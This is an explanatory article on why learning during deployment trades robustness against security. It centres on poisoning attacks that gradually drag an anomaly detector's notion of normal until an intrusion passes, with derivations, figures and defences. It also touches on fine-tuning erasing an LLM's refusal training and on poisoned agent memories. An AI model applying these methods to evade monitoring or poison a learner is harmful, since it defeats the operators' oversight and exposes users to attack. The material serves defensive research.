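# Why robustness and security can conflict in AI systems that keep learning during deployment

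## What robustness, security and learning in deployment mean

Developers usually train a machine-learning model, test it and release it, and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed until the next release. Some systems keep learning while people use them. Network monitors, spam filters and recommender systems often do, because the data they receive changes from month to month. This helps them keep working as conditions change, but it also lets anyone who can feed them data change how they behave, including people who want them to fail.

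An anomaly-based network monitor, for example, learns what ordinary traffic looks like on one network and raises an alarm at anything else, so it can catch kinds of attack that nobody has recorded before. But ordinary traffic changes. When a company installs new software that sends data in unfamiliar patterns, the monitor raises more false alarms than its operators can handle. The obvious remedy is to have the monitor relearn what is normal every day.

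Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IDSForge* on five days of benchmark traffic from a network of 25 users. After learning from Monday's harmless traffic alone, their monitor had an F1 score of 97.55% on a test set covering the whole week. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught.) Adding harmless traffic from each following day raised the score to 99.65%. In a separate test, they froze the underlying model and updated only its detection rules. The share of alarms that were correct then fell by 19.48 percentage points, which they attribute mostly to false alarms set off by new applications.

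Their monitor describes normal traffic as a set of boxes, each a list of permitted ranges for features such as average packet length. Over the week, the average box's normalised volume grew from 0.12 to 0.68. The monitor improved by accepting more traffic as normal, and traffic it has accepted stays accepted through later updates unless an operator deletes the rule. All the traffic it learned from in the experiment was harmless, but on a live network Fu and colleagues rely on trusted operators to confirm that an alarm was false. They leave protection against manipulated confirmations to future work.

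Without operators, a monitor could learn from whatever traffic it already classifies as normal. An intruder planning an attack that the monitor would catch today could then send harmless traffic that falls just inside the border of normal, on the side nearest the planned attack. The next update would shift the border slightly towards the attack. After enough repetitions, the attack would fall inside the border and raise no alarm. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analysed this attack on a simple monitor and warned that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect.

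### Robustness and security

Daily relearning protects the monitor against changes made without harmful intent but exposes it to deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes robustness from security by this difference in cause. **Robustness** is maintaining performance when conditions change or faults occur without anyone intending harm. **Security** is maintaining intended behaviour when someone deliberately tries to change or exploit the system. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces images in a slightly different format, a diagnostic model that still works is robust. If somebody alters a few pixels to make the model misread a scan, that is a security problem.

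Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" more widely than this. Many papers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to attack, typically to inputs that an attacker has altered in ways people can hardly see. If "robustness" covers both meanings, the same update can make the monitor both more and less robust, which obscures the trade-off. Resistance to attack belongs under security, where Nolte and colleagues also put it. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines listed resilience to attack under "technical robustness", but the European Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act.

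Nolte and colleagues nonetheless call the Act's split artificial, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act covers both accidents and attacks. The split may matter little to an operator whose system has just failed, since the damage may be the same either way. It matters more to a designer deciding whether a system should learn in use, because learning can help the system handle accidental change but also make it more vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

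### Forms of learning in deployment

Learning in deployment is any change to a system's parameters or stored memory caused by data it encounters in use. A fixed model's parameters, by contrast, do not change between approved releases. Forms of learning in deployment differ in how quickly an update takes effect and who can review it beforehand.

Scheduled retraining is the slowest form of learning in deployment. Operators collect the data of the past day or month and produce a new model from them. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) distinguishes between training from scratch on each new batch and adjusting the existing parameters. The data come from everyone who used the system in the meantime, including attackers. But before the new model goes live, the operators can test it, compare it with the old one and discard it if necessary.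 They may not do so, and a model can then get worse even without an attacker. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that labelled its own training data, retrained on the labels without anyone verifying them, and got steadily worse.

Commercial monitors can update on a rolling basis. Microsoft says its security product Sentinel "continuously learns from your environment", with baselines of normal behaviour that span ten days to six months. According to Microsoft's documentation, one Sentinel detector flags anyone who creates a local account on the organisation's machines today but created none in the previous 14 days. Those 14 days are the detector's *window*, the stretch of recent data it uses. If someone created an account last week, the detector won't flag them for creating another today, whatever their reason for creating the first.

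In the most frequent form of retraining, a model updates after every data point. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe the attacker's access to the training data in terms of file permissions. An outsider cannot "write" to the data, meaning edit what the system has stored, but can "append" to it by sending more traffic. Each update takes effect at once, so no person can review it, but an automatic filter can. For example, a rule might let the monitor learn only from traffic it already accepts. The intruder in the opening case obeys that rule at every step.

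Test-time adaptation goes further still, updating a model on the same unlabelled inputs it has to process. An image classifier might adjust itself to fog using the foggy pictures people submit. Whoever submits inputs therefore also supplies the training data, and without labels there is little to check an update against. *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) describes a similar monitor with a partial safeguard. The monitor learns to represent traffic from an unlabelled stream that contains attacks, but it fits its final measure of "normal" only on a small set of traffic known to be clean. The safeguard is partial because the system also guesses labels for the stream, by sorting it into clusters and treating a whole cluster as normal if a single clean sample falls into it.

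Assistants built on large language models mostly learn by storing notes and consulting them later. Their parameters rarely change in use, which *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes to the tendency of such models to lose old skills when they acquire new ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run continuously, lists reflections on past tasks, records of experience and libraries of skills among the things they store. Some of this material comes from the user, and some comes from the web pages, e-mails and documents that the assistant reads while working. A stored note can affect the assistant's next task, but a person can still read it and delete it, which is far easier than making sense of a million changed parameters. The review only prevents harm if it happens before the assistant uses the note.

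### Drift, poisoning and evasion

*Drift* is a real change over time in the data a system receives or in the correct answers for that data. New software on a network is one example. A system can also cause drift itself. Nolte and colleagues give the example of film recommendations, which change what viewers like and so change the data the recommender receives next. In attack detection, drift is constant. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) attributes this to attackers, who adopt new tools as they appear and change tactics because defenders are tracking them, and to legitimate users, whose habits also keep changing.

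Correctly labelled data about an attacker's new tool are accurate even though the tool is hostile, and a detector that learns from them improves. *Poisoning* means supplying data so that a system learns something that serves the attacker. The traffic just inside the border of normal was poison, although each piece was harmless on its own. In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that it gets wrong, such as a malicious request that resembles an ordinary one. Freezing a model's parameters rules out poisoning through use, but it does not protect against evasion or against tampering with the data gathered before release.

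Barreno and colleagues built their taxonomy of attacks around the same division. A *causative* attack alters training by influencing the data, while an *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model, by probing it or analysing it offline. The second axis is the kind of harm. An *integrity* attack gets intrusions classified as normal, and an *availability* attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. The third axis runs from targeted attacks, which focus on one particular intrusion, to indiscriminate ones, which cover any intrusion. The slow attack on the monitor is a targeted, causative integrity attack. An attacker could also mount a causative availability attack by teaching the monitor to reject legitimate web connections until an administrator switches it off.

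The 2006 paper also contains an early formal statement of the conflict. Its starting point is the standard recipe for choosing a prediction rule f from training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

f* = the f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

The sum measures how badly f fits the training data. J(f) penalises rules that are complicated or that depart from what the designers expected in advance, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With a large λ, the data have little effect on f, so poisoning does little harm, but the system also adapts little to genuine changes in the traffic. With a small λ, the system follows the data closely, including any that an attacker sent. Barreno and colleagues call their discussion of defences speculative, and a single λ crudely simplifies the many choices in a real system. Still, the formula shows that the difficulty arises because the same λ applies to legitimate and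 malicious data, unless the designers have some other way to tell them apart.

### Absorbing new data and keeping old knowledge

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets while trying to keep what it learned earlier. Its central difficulty, which exists even without attackers, is balancing stability and plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define *stability* as retaining performance on earlier tasks and *plasticity* as the ability to learn from new data. A model whose parameters never change is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while one that adjusts freely to each new batch may overwrite the parameters it needs for earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

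Plasticity can also decline as training continues. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models on eight languages in turn, using five billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each round, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Models of every size they tried, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became worse at it. The smallest model declined after the first round, while one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. Leading models are much larger, so the decline may start much later for them, though the researchers doubt that size alone would prevent it.

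Both failures matter for a system that learns in deployment. If it loses plasticity, it can no longer adapt to drift, which reduces the gain in robustness that justified the learning. If it forgets, it may stop recognising an attack that it used to catch. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) warns that evaluators who test only at the end of each task can miss an ability that disappears and later comes back. In a network monitor, an intrusion could happen during such a gap.

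### Three ways in which learning can harm security

**Learning during deployment gives attackers a way to influence the system.** A few malicious requests can be enough. *WAPP* (2026) tested a web firewall that learns from live traffic what each field of a web form normally contains, and blocks anything else. On the username field of a practice application, the learned policy counted as "Degraded" when 0.2% of the traffic was poisoned and "Broken" at 0.5%. With 990 legitimate records in the training data, that is about two and five malicious requests. "Broken" means a failure score above 0.40, where the score combines the share of malicious requests let through with the share of learned rules that admit at least one. The experiment assumed that existing filters had missed the poisoned requests, and the figures are for one field of one test application. A free-text field let attacks through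 even without poisoning, so some of the weakness lay in the learning task itself. On a separate data set, filtering the traffic for signs of trustworthiness before learning raised the measured resilience from 53% to 90%.

Further training can erase a model's earlier safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B, a small language model from 2023, to refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on 5,000 harmless mathematics problems. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded 66.0% of the time. When the researchers mixed 250 stored safety examples into the further training and kept the model's responses to them close to its earlier ones, the rate was 0.5%, and the mathematics score was slightly lower (22.0% rather than 24.8%).

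This was a one-off training job of the kind a provider runs for a customer, so it shows what parameter updates can do to earlier safety training, but not how often learning during deployment has that effect. The effect also varies greatly with the data. After ordinary training on film reviews, the rate was only 6.2%. That variation is somewhat hard to reconcile with *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which describes the loss of safe behaviour as "a structural property of fine-tuning itself".

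Older work found a similar decline in resistance to attack. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), tasks a model had learned earlier were easier to attack than those it had learned recently. Adversarial training is a standard defence in which a model trains on deliberately perturbed inputs so that it resists evasion. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) found that it made continual learners forget old tasks faster.

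**It makes earlier tests out of date.** A security test gives evidence about the model as it was when tested. An update changes the model, so the evidence may no longer apply, even if nobody has attacked the system and it has forgotten nothing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that continual learning could lead a previously safe model to behave unsafely, which would undermine any oversight that concentrates on the model itself. It suggests monitoring after release as a possible remedy. Another is to test every update before it takes effect, as the firewall in *WAPP* does by replaying legitimate and malicious requests against each candidate rule. A system that updates after every data point has no time for such tests unless its operators delay the updates, which makes it slower to adapt to changing traffic.

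## How forgetting old data speeds up both adaptation and attack

When a monitor updates after every data point, old and new data together determine what it treats as normal. If it discards old data, each new point has more influence, no matter who sent it. Kloft and Laskov calculated how much this helps an attacker against one simple detector, first in 2010 and more fully in a 2012 journal paper.

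The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point in space and computes the mean of the points it has learned from. It treats points inside a ball of radius r around that mean as normal and raises an alarm at any new point outside it. Several published intrusion detectors work this way, partly because it needs very little computation. The detector learns only from points inside the ball, so points outside it don't move the mean. The radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after inspecting false alarms, and because attackers could poison a self-adjusting radius as well as the mean.

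### Two ways of updating the mean

Suppose the detector starts from n harmless points with mean c₀ and has since accepted i more, which brings the mean to cᵢ. If it keeps all its data, the next accepted point x is one of n + i + 1, and the mean moves towards x by that fraction of the distance between them:

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (x − cᵢ) / (n + i + 1)

A detector with a window always works with n points, so to admit x it must drop an older point, x_old:

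cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (x − x_old) / n

The dropped point could be the oldest, a random one or the one most similar to x. Kloft and Laskov do most of their mathematics for a fourth option, "average-out", which subtracts the current mean in place of any actual point:

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (x − cᵢ) / n

Under this rule, each update multiplies the weight of every old point by 1 − 1/n, so old points fade gradually. The detector only has to store the mean. The formula is the same as the one for keeping every point, except that the denominator stays at n instead of growing with each new point.

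### How far an attacker can drag the mean

To carry out the gradual attack described earlier, an attacker has to drag the ball until it covers a malicious request, A, that starts outside it. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the *relative displacement* D, which is the distance the mean has moved towards A, in radii:

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Here a is an arrow of length one pointing from c₀ to A, and the dot product measures the movement in that direction. If A lies half a radius beyond the border, the attacker needs D = 0.5.

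The most effective point to send lies on the line from the current mean to A, exactly on the border of the ball. The detector would reject anything farther out, and any other point in the ball would pull less strongly towards A. At every step, then, x − cᵢ has length r and points at A. Substituting this into the update rules and dividing by r gives:

- all data kept: Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ + 1/(n + i + 1)
- window (average-out): Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ + 1/n

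With the window, every attack point gains 1/n of a radius. After i attack points, the displacement is

D = i/n

With all data kept, the gains shrink from 1/(n + 1) for the first attack point to 1/(n + i) for the last. Each gain 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between t = n + k − 1 and t = n + k. The sum of the gains is therefore smaller than the whole area from n to n + i, which equals ln(n + i) − ln(n). This gives

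D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

and, solving for the number of attack points,

i ≥ n(exp(D) − 1)

So the attacker's effort grows in proportion to D if the detector has a window, and exponentially with D if it keeps everything.

The exponential result is older than Kloft and Laskov's work. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of this detector to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a paper by Nelson and Joseph (2006). Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof and added the window. The growth is exponential because, as Barreno and colleagues explain, the points an attacker places early make the ball harder to move later.

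*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) also covers detectors that retrain in batches. Over T rounds of retraining, the attacker needs at least n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n points, with D measured in radii. Each round can move the mean only by less than one radius, however many points the attacker sends, because all of them must lie inside the ball as it stood before that round. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, an attacker needs about 34,400 points with ten rounds and 255,000 with four. With three rounds, no number of points is enough. Retraining rarely therefore hinders the attacker, but it also leaves the detector out of date between rounds.

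### A worked example

Suppose n = 1,000 and an attacker has to move the mean by 3 radii. The attacker needs 3,000 points with the window, but at least 1,000 × (exp(3) − 1), or about 19,090, if all data is kept.

Now suppose that nobody is attacking, but the true mean of the traffic jumps to a new position and stays there. Assume that the detector accepts every genuine point. If it keeps all its data, its mean covers i/(n + i) of the distance after i new points, so it takes 9,000 points to cover 90%. With the window, each new point closes on average 1/n of the remaining gap, so (1 − 1/n)^i of the gap is left after i points, and the mean covers 90% of the distance after about 2,300 points.

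Keeping everything slows this attack by a factor of 6.4 and adaptation by a factor of 3.9. The same formulas give the figures for other settings:

| Detector | Attack points to move the mean 3 radii | Attack points to move it 0.18 radii | Genuine points to cover 90% of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 1,000 points | 3,000 | 180 | 2,300 |
| Window of 10,000 points | 30,000 | 1,800 | 23,000 |
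| All data kept, 1,000 points so far | 19,090 | 197 | 9,000 |
| All data kept, 10,000 points so far | 190,900 | 1,970 | 90,000 |

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, but making the window ten times longer makes both the attack and adaptation ten times slower. Keeping all the data instead can be a better trade-off or a much worse one, depending on how large a displacement the attacker needs. The column for 0.18 radii matters because none of the real exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests needed a larger displacement than that. At that distance, the attacker needs only 17 more points against a detector that starts with 1,000 points and keeps everything than against one that uses the window, but the detector that keeps everything adapts almost four times more slowly. The exponential protection becomes substantial only for targets far outside the ball.

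A detector that keeps all its data also adapts more slowly over time. After it has learned from 10,000 points, it needs 90,000 more to adapt to the next genuine shift, whereas a detector with a window of 1,000 points still needs only 2,300. Nelson concedes that this makes the detector considerably less useful. Kloft and Laskov, in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), call unlimited memory an unrealistic assumption for the same reason.

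The assumption that the detector accepts every genuine point makes adaptation look easier than it sometimes is. If new software suddenly moves traffic well outside the ball, the detector rejects the new points and learns nothing from them, with or without a window, even though the same rule lets the gradual attack through.

### Choosing what to forget

The figures for the window hold exactly for the average-out rule, and removing a random point gives the same displacement on average. Always removing the oldest point speeds up both adaptation and attack. The detector covers 90% of a genuine shift after 900 points, when nine-tenths of its window is new. By the same calculation as before, an attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the mean by 3 radii, compared with 3,000 under average-out. Each attack point moves the mean further because it replaces an old point that the mean has already moved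 away from.

Removing the point most similar to the new one preserves variety in the window, but an attacker can still shift the mean. Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for this rule, so they simulated it with a window of 100 artificial points and 500 attack points. The mean moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps everything, but with many it was faster than under average-out. Real web traffic has many dimensions. In their data, it took 250 to capture 99% of the variation among requests.

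Designers have to choose a window even when they expect no attack. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) describes this choice as a balance between two errors, because a longer window averages out more random noise but includes more data from conditions that no longer hold. The risk of attack is a reason to prefer a longer window than this balance alone would suggest. But forgetting is still the standard way to adapt. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews methods that retrain when they detect a change, and reports that they typically store recent data in a sliding window or buffer and discard the oldest when it is full. Other methods keep all the samples but give new ones more weight, which also increases the influence of whoever sends them.

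### When the attacker controls only part of the data

So far, the attacker has supplied every point that the detector learned from. On a real network, ordinary traffic arrives in between and pulls the mean back. Kloft and Laskov model this for the average-out rule by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability v and from ordinary users otherwise. An attack point moves the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. An ordinary point lies, on average, at the original mean, so it pulls the detector's mean back by D/n. The pull strengthens as the mean moves away, until the two effects cancel:

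v = (1 − v)D, so D = v/(1 − v)

The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can expect to move the mean by at most 0.11 radii, and one who controls half, by at most 1 radius. This guarantee is stronger than the exponential one, under which distant targets are very hard to reach but not impossible.

The window's length does not change the limit, but it determines how quickly the attacker approaches it and how far chance can move the mean past its expected position. With n = 1,000 and v = 10%, the expected displacement reaches 90% of its limit after about 2,560 points in total, only slightly more than the 2,300 that the detector needs to follow a genuine change. A detector that keeps all its data has the same limit, because the forward and backward pulls still cancel at the same place, but it approaches the limit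 more slowly. A longer memory therefore mostly delays a patient attacker who has a steady share of the traffic.

The limit depends on two assumptions that favour the defender. One is that ordinary traffic keeps its original mean throughout the attack. This is usually false, which is why detectors learn in deployment, and if ordinary traffic drifts towards A, the attacker has less to do.

The other assumption, which Kloft and Laskov themselves call "rather artificial", is that the detector accepts every ordinary point even after the ball has moved. In practice, as the ball moves towards A, some ordinary points on the far side end up outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attack speeds up.

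Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a second model, in which the detector learns only from ordinary points that fall inside the ball at the time. To stop the attack from accelerating, they add a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and the attack has failed. The expected displacement is then at most

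D ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 10% of the data and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117 radii, barely more than the 0.111 in the simpler model. The proof also requires ordinary traffic to be symmetrical along the line of attack, so that resetting the detector does not itself help the attacker.

For practical use, Kloft and Laskov propose switching off learning when false alarms reach the limit. Operators first need a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, so the detector would hold new data for, say, 24 hours and learn from them only if the rate was acceptable. This delay makes the detector slower to adapt than if it updated after every point. A more basic problem is that a genuine change in traffic also raises false alarms, so the rule could stop the learning just when the detector needs it.

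### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on web requests they had recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 requests at random to serve as ordinary traffic and generated 69 attacks from 20 known exploits with a standard toolkit for testing defences. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences.

In the first test, the attacker controlled all the new traffic. The detector held 250 requests, and each time it added a new one, it dropped the most similar old one. For each exploit, the researchers sent poisoned requests until the detector accepted the exploit as normal. This took roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the number the detector started with. The mean moved at a steady rate, about half as fast as D = i/n predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the approximations they had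 to make, since no valid request may correspond exactly to the ideal attack point. They built the poisoned requests by joining pieces of ordinary ones. An attacker can hide these pieces in a part of the request that the web server ignores, where they cause no error.

The researchers then considered attackers with a limited share of the traffic. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball. Using these distances as D in the formula for the limit, an attacker would need from 5.5% of the traffic for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the farthest. The researchers simulated attacks with these two exploits, this time under the average-out rule. The attack with the nearest exploit failed with 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded with 6%, while the attack with the farthest failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

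The close match supports the formula, but the simulations drew their ordinary traffic from a fixed pool, so they did not test what happens when that traffic drifts during an attack. The protection the thresholds offer also depends on how much traffic a site gets. On a very busy site, Kloft and Laskov expect that 5% or more of the traffic would be too much for most attackers to generate. On a site with 1,000 legitimate requests a day, an attacker could reach even the 15.2% threshold with only about 180 extra requests a day.

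In a separate experiment, the researchers examined the false-alarm rule using a detector that initially rejected about 0.1% of ordinary requests. They concluded that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. They warn that too low a limit would leave learning switched off almost permanently, while too high a limit could let an attack pass unnoticed.

### How far the results apply

The calculations assume an attacker who knows the detector's exact state at every step and always sends the best possible point. Kloft and Laskov justify this assumption with the standard principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. An attacker who can eavesdrop on the same traffic could also train a close copy of the detector. A less informed attacker would need more points, so the table shows the least effort an attack would take. It does not show how often such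 attacks happen or how much effort a typical attacker would spend.

They also apply to one simple kind of detector. The mathematics still holds if the detector first transforms its data so that the border of "normal" can take more complicated shapes, although the attacker may then be unable to construct the ideal points. It does not hold for a neural network, so researchers have to measure the effect of poisoned updates there by experiment.

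Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a method that could in principle apply to any learner that updates one point at a time. They too consider an attacker who supplies a fixed share of the data, observes every update and chooses the next poisoned point accordingly. Their method computes a certificate, an upper limit on the average long-run harm any such attacker can do. They applied it to a running mean with the same constant-weight update as the average-out rule, adding random noise as a possible defence, and to a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. They leave more complex learners to future work.

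Bose and colleagues use the certificate to choose the learner's settings, by minimising

expected loss without an attack + κ × certified worst-case loss

where κ sets how much weight the designer gives to security. The first term measures performance on ordinary data that do not change over time. It therefore captures what a defence costs in accuracy under stable conditions, but leaves out how much more slowly the learner would follow a genuine change.

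## Why a learner may be unable to tell an attack from a real change

A monitor that stops learning when false alarms rise will also stop when harmless new software causes the rise. Better tuning cannot fully solve this problem, because if an attacker can produce the same data as a genuine change, no rule based on the data alone can adapt to the change and ignore the attack.

Suppose a company installs backup software that sends large files abroad every night. The network monitor should learn to treat this traffic as normal. Now suppose the company has installed nothing, and an intruder sends traffic with exactly the same features to prepare for stealing files later. The monitor should not learn from this traffic. But it receives the same data in both cases, so it learns from them with the same probability, p. It makes a mistake with probability 1 − p if the change is genuine and with probability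 p if it is an attack. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any rule the monitor uses to decide when to learn. A rule that learns from only 1% of such attacks therefore ignores 99% of the genuine changes that look the same.

Most imitations of a genuine change are imperfect. The total variation distance, d, between two sources of data is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The probability of accepting an attack as genuine and the probability of ignoring a genuine change add up to at least 1 − d. If d is 0.1, a rule that accepts 1% of attacks still ignores at least 89% of genuine changes. The distance usually grows as data accumulate, so waiting makes an imperfect imitation easier to detect.

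*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives a small example of how such confusion reduces a learner's reward. A learner repeatedly chooses between two options, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. For the first C rounds, an attacker makes them look identical. The learner can only guess, so on average it loses C/2 in reward.

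### What can break the symmetry

The argument assumes that the learner has only data that the attacker can imitate. Labels from someone the attacker cannot influence would distinguish an attack from a real change, but they are expensive and often arrive late. Experts can usually label only part of a stream, so learners tend to request labels for the points that look most novel. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that a fake change produces many such points. Even if the experts recognise every one as fake, labelling them still uses the experts' time and budget.

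*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when labels arrive late in fraud detection, poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone detects it. The evidence of the damage may then be in the same labels that operators would normally use to check the model, so the paper concludes that monitoring alone cannot solve the problem.

Knowing where the data come from can also help. An operator who knows that the IT department installed backup software on Monday has evidence that no analysis of the traffic could provide. Knowing an attacker's limits can help too. If attackers can supply only a small share of the data, or can alter it only for a short time, a large and lasting change is probably real. Waiting gives labels time to arrive and forces an attacker to keep imitating a real change, but meanwhile the system runs on an outdated model.

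### A theorem about continual learning

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study how far a learner can get without such help. Their learner receives a sequence of tasks, each with its own data. For task t, it chooses the parameters w that minimise

average loss on task t + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where wₜ₋₁ is the model it had before. The second term penalises moving away from the old model. A matrix Hₜ sets the strength of this penalty in each direction, and an infinitely strong penalty freezes the model. The penalty resembles the λ in Barreno and colleagues' formula, except that the designer can change it from task to task.

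The attacker knows the current model and can alter the data of some tasks. Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties:

- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total number, T. It is infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however long the learning continues. Poisoning one task in every thousand for ever therefore counts as frequent.
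- **Size.** M limits the average squared alteration to a poisoned task. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Shift.** A shifted attack changes the average of the data, while a non-shifted one adds noise that averages out to zero.

They then ask whether the learner's error is certain to shrink towards zero as the tasks accumulate:

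| Frequency | Size | Shift | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, if the learner checks each task against the previous one |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with specially chosen penalties |

The proof for the first two rows uses a very simple problem, in which the learner estimates one number, w*, from one noisy measurement per task. Here the update rule is a weighted average of the old estimate, with weight cₜ, and the new measurement, with weight 1 − cₜ. A stronger penalty means a larger cₜ. If the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement, the expected error after T tasks is

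Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(w₀ − w* − Δ)

where w₀ is the starting estimate. To learn w*, the learner has to forget its starting point, which means that the product of the weights must shrink to zero. But then the error tends to Δ. If the product does not shrink to zero, part of the starting error remains for ever, even when nobody attacks.

Suppose the true value is 10, the learner starts at 0 and the attacker adds 2 to each of 50 measurements. With c = 0.9, the learner's expected estimate is 9.95 without the attack and 11.94 with it. With c = 0.999, the estimates are 0.49 and 0.59. The larger c reduces the attack's effect to about 0.1, but it also prevents the learner from learning much about the true value.

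Hu and Duan call this an "identifiability crisis". The poisoned measurements are exactly what honest ones would be if the true value were 12. In this example, the problem affects any method that relies on the measurements alone, because a method that answered 10 would be wrong whenever the true value was 12.

Noise without a shift causes failure for a different reason. Averaging T measurements reduces the variance of independent noise by at most a factor of T. If the attacker can increase the noise variance in proportion to T, the variance of the average does not shrink as T grows.

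The theorem is narrower than the abstract's claim that "no defense succeeds" against such attacks. It shows only that methods using this update rule fail on some problems when an attacker poisons every task. It does not show that a learner with a trusted store of old data would also fail. Failure to converge also does not always mean a large error, because the lasting damage is small when Δ is small.

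### Comparing each task with the one before

When attacks are infrequent, a learner could reject any task that moves the model unusually far. Hu and Duan explain that this is unreliable because a large move may come from a poisoned task pulling an uncorrupted model away from the truth, or from a clean task pulling a corrupted model back toward it.

Their task-to-task check avoids this ambiguity by comparing the last two updates:

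dₜ = ‖D₁(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − D₂(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)‖

The matrices D₁ and D₂ weight the two updates so that the model's state before them cancels out. In the one-number problem, the score dₜ equals the gap between the two latest measurements, |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|, so earlier poisoning doesn't affect it. A very high score suggests that the attacker poisoned at least one of the two tasks but doesn't show which one, so the learner discards both updates and returns to wₜ₋₂.

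For linear models, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. With ten poisoned tasks, reaching the same bound therefore takes 100 times as many total tasks as with one.

The researchers tested the check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. They split each collection's 50,000 training images into 100 tasks of 500 and poisoned ten tasks chosen at random. For CIFAR-100, a pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and only a final linear layer learned from them. The attacker added 10 to each number. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a small network from scratch, and the check raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five.

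The check caught all the attacks in both tests. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that had not been attacked. Two standard methods learned more slowly without the check: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and iCaRL, which stores examples and mixes them into later training. iCaRL coped better than EWC because its stored examples were clean. On CIFAR-100, accuracy alone gave little sign of the attacks, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed them.

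Neither the proof nor the experiments included a genuine change. The proof assumes that all tasks have the same correct parameters, and the researchers shuffled the images before dividing them into tasks, so unpoisoned tasks differed only by chance. In the one-number problem, a genuine jump from 10 to 12 would raise the score as much as an attacker adding 2. The learner would discard the two tasks around the jump and reset. The published algorithm does not score the first task after a reset, and later tasks would be similar to one another, so the learner would then adopt the new value. It would adopt an attacker's value in the same way if the attacker poisoned every task from that point on.

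If attacks are frequent, a learner that rejects suspect tasks could have nothing left to learn from. When the attacker only adds bounded noise, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalties so that no one direction dominates the error. They do this because the attacker does most damage by concentrating the noise where the model reacts most strongly. In a test on CIFAR-100 in which the attacker could alter every task, with M = 2,000, a learner with this defence learned faster than one using EWC. iCaRL, which had done better under occasional attacks, did worse than EWC.

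### The same conflict in repeated decisions

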